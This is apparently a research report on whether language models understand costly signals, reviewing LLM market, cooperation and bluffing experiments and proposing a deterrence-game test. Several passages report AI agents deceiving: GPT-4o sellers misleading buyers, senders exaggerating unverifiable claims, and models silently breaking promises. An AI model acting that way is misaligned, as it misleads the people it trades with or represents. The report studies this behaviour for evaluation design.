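*Verification Required* (2026) compares communication between language models at different levels of verifiability. Senders invented and exaggerated far more when they could say anything. Receivers' judgement was worst in that condition and best when senders had to disclose verifiable information. Receivers sensibly became more pessimistic as messages became less credible, but they did not judge well enough to make up for the missing evidence. The models that were best at sending tended to be poor at receiving, so testing one skill reveals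 little about the other.

### Deposits, contracts and expensive goods

The closest thing to a tied-hands signal in these experiments is a deposit backing a seller's claim. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market in which copies of GPT-4o bought and sold goods. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, but buyers learned it only after paying. A seller could attach a *warrant* to an advertisement by placing money in escrow. A misled buyer could challenge the warrant for a fixed fee and collect the seller's escrowed money. An honest seller always got the money back.

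Sellers misled buyers when they had only their reputations to protect, but did so less when warrants were available. This fits the theory of tied hands.

The experiment leaves two gaps. First, a warrant also compensates the buyer, who may prefer a product with a warrant because it is insured, without inferring anything about the seller's honesty. Second, a warrant backs a claim about a product, which the buyer can check by using it. A threat concerns what the sender will do later, and in the deterrence game the challenger can test it only by risking a war.

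*CoopEval* (2026) lets models make binding agreements. Each model proposes a contract, or a mediator that would act for the players, and the group votes on the proposals. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) summarises *CoopEval* as finding that contracts and mediators worked particularly well among capable models. This suggests that such models can use a commitment when the rules supply one. But these are cooperation problems in which the players know each other's payoffs, so they do not test whether a model can infer another player's resolve from the commitment that player accepts.

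That difference may matter, because a dispute between a defender and a challenger is asymmetric, and models seem to have more trouble when the players' positions differ. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that models did poorly in asymmetric settings of a bargaining task in which they negotiated the terms of their own contracts.

Spending money to impress others has also been tested, if only roughly. In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate people who shopped, lived ordinary days and went on first dates. The agents bought far more luxury goods when they had a social life, and prices rose. According to the theory of costly signals, the high prices might have caused the demand, since only the rich can afford to waste money. But purchases rose even more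 when prices were held fixed. The researchers conclude that the agents were copying each other and that the cost of the goods did not drive the demand.

This is a reason for caution about expecting models to understand sunk costs. A model may treat a costly action as impressive because people do so in many of the texts it was trained on, without working out who else could have borne the cost of imitating it. However, the agents were playing characters with everyday lives, and they were not given a game that rewarded working this out.

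*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) uses Spence's job market game, with simple learning algorithms rather than language models as the players. Its version of the game has both a separating and a pooling equilibrium, so agents that learn to play an equilibrium may still settle on one in which the signal carries no information.

The game closest to calling a bluff is in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). Each player receives a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which of the other player's claims to challenge. A challenger gains 4 by exposing a false claim and loses 2 by challenging a true one. A player is therefore indifferent between challenging and accepting a claim that has a one-in-three chance of being false, since 4 × 1/3 = 2 × 2/3. The models varied widely in how they played.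 The paper's first version compared them with the wrong target because its equations described a slightly different game from the one the models played.

None of these experiments both gives one player a private level of resolve and compares a sunk cost with a tied-hands cost of the same size. No published study that does this had been found by October 2026, though one may exist.

### A proposed test

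The following test is this report's own proposal. It uses the deterrence game because sinking a cost in that game can be convincing even when only staking the same cost would not be.

Suppose the defender can send one signal. In the sunk version, it loses 0.4 as soon as it signals. In the staked version, it loses 0.4 only if the challenger attacks and the defender yields. The researcher describes everything else in the same words in both versions.

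No low-type defender will sink the 0.4, but some will bluff if they only risk losing it. A model that distinguishes the two signals should therefore attack less often when the defender has sunk the 0.4.

The expected gap in attack rates is small. In equilibrium, challengers attack after a signal 67 per cent of the time in the staked version, where only 8 per cent of low types bluff, and 60 per cent of the time in the sunk version. A researcher who drew the challenger's value at random would need roughly 800 decisions in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Most of these decisions would be uninformative, because a challenger that values the good at less than 0.83 should stay away in both versions and one that values it at more than 1 should attack in both.

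The researcher could instead give the model a value of 0.9 every time and tell it that the defender knows only that the value is between 0 and 2.5. The model should then stay away in the sunk version and attack in the staked one. But it would lose only 0.04 by attacking after a sunk cost and gain only 0.03 by attacking after a staked one, so a slight error in its arithmetic would change its decision.

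A better choice is the version of the game where the challenger's value is at most 1.5 and the cost is 0.55. About a quarter of low types then bluff if the cost is staked, and still none do if it is sunk. The table shows how often a challenger should attack after a signal, including two cases where the timing of the cost should make no difference.

| Highest value to the challenger | Cost of the signal | Attacks if sunk | Attacks if staked |
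|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 60% | 67% |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 33% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 33% | 33% |

About 55 decisions in each version would be enough to detect the gap between 33 and 59 per cent.

These percentages apply if the defenders play the equilibrium. If the defenders are also language models and the low types among them never bluff, a challenger would be right to treat the two signals alike. The researcher should therefore begin with defenders that follow a programmed strategy, and tell the challenger that every defender does what is best for itself. The researcher can run games between two models later and compare the challenger's choices with how often the defenders actually bluffed.

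The model should also play the defender. A low type should refuse to sink 0.4 whatever it expects the challenger to do, because even complete success would be worth only 0.32, so its answer is easy to score. Whether a low type should stake 0.4 depends on how often it thinks challengers will believe it. A high type should be willing to send either signal. Testing both roles matters because, in *Verification Required*, good senders were often poor receivers. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models which reason at length often fail to turn their reasoning into effective communication.

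All this assumes that the model's choices depend on the points it stands to win or lose. The researcher can check this first by offering the model simple choices with no opponent, such as whether to give up 0.4 points for a prize of 0.32 points. If the model accepts that trade, its sunk costs would be worthless as signals.

### Ruling out easier explanations

A language model's training data probably included Spence and Fearon, or summaries of them. The model might attack less after a sunk cost because it has learned that sunk costs are supposed to show resolve, without working out whether a low type would pay this one. The two table rows with equal percentages help detect this. At a cost of 0.6 in the first game, neither signal attracts bluffers. At 1.1 in the second, low types copy the staked signal, but they will then fight if attacked. A model that attacks less after the sunk cost than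 after the staked signal in these cases is responding to the label.

The researcher can also vary the reason for the payment but keep the amount the same. Suppose the challenger values the good at 0.8 in the game where the highest possible value is 1.5 and the two types are equally common. The table shows the challenger's expected gain from attacking.

| How the defender came to bear the cost of 0.55 | Gain from attacking a defender that bears it | Gain from attacking one that does not |
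|---|---|---|
| It chose to sink it | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| It chose to stake it | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| A lottery made it pay | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| A binding rule makes low types pay | 0.80 | −0.08 |

The lottery shows whether the model is impressed by spending as such, since the challenger should attack whether or not the defender has paid.

The binding rule is a harder test. It is the reversed signalling rule of Sawada and colleagues, with the payment kept at 0.55 so that the challenger sees the same action as in the first row but should respond in the opposite way. Few texts discuss this arrangement, so a model is less likely to have memorised the answer. A model that still treats payment as a sign of strength will leave weak defenders alone and attack strong ones.

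The researcher should also vary the wording, since Lorè and colleagues found that the way they described a game could reverse the effect of a message. The researcher could present the same numbers as a border dispute, a conflict between two firms that want the same week on a computer cluster, or a game between two players called X and Y. Some versions should avoid words such as "signal", "threat", "resolve" and "bluff", which might prompt a model to give the textbook answer. The researcher should also change the order of the options and multiply all the payoffs by a positive constant, since neither change should affect the choice.

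The score should depend on what the model does rather than what it says. Shi and colleagues found that models often broke a promise without mentioning it, and a model might also explain costly signalling fluently and then attack the wrong defender. The researcher should solve the game exactly as the program runs it, including any rounding of the payoffs and any limit on the choices, to avoid a mistaken target like the one in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures*.

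People should take the same test, because Quek's human receivers did not give way to sunk costs as senders expected. A model that ignores sunk costs may therefore be no worse than the person it bargains for. If a model did pass, a high type in a market with both people and programs would have to know which it was facing before deciding whether a sunk cost was worth paying.
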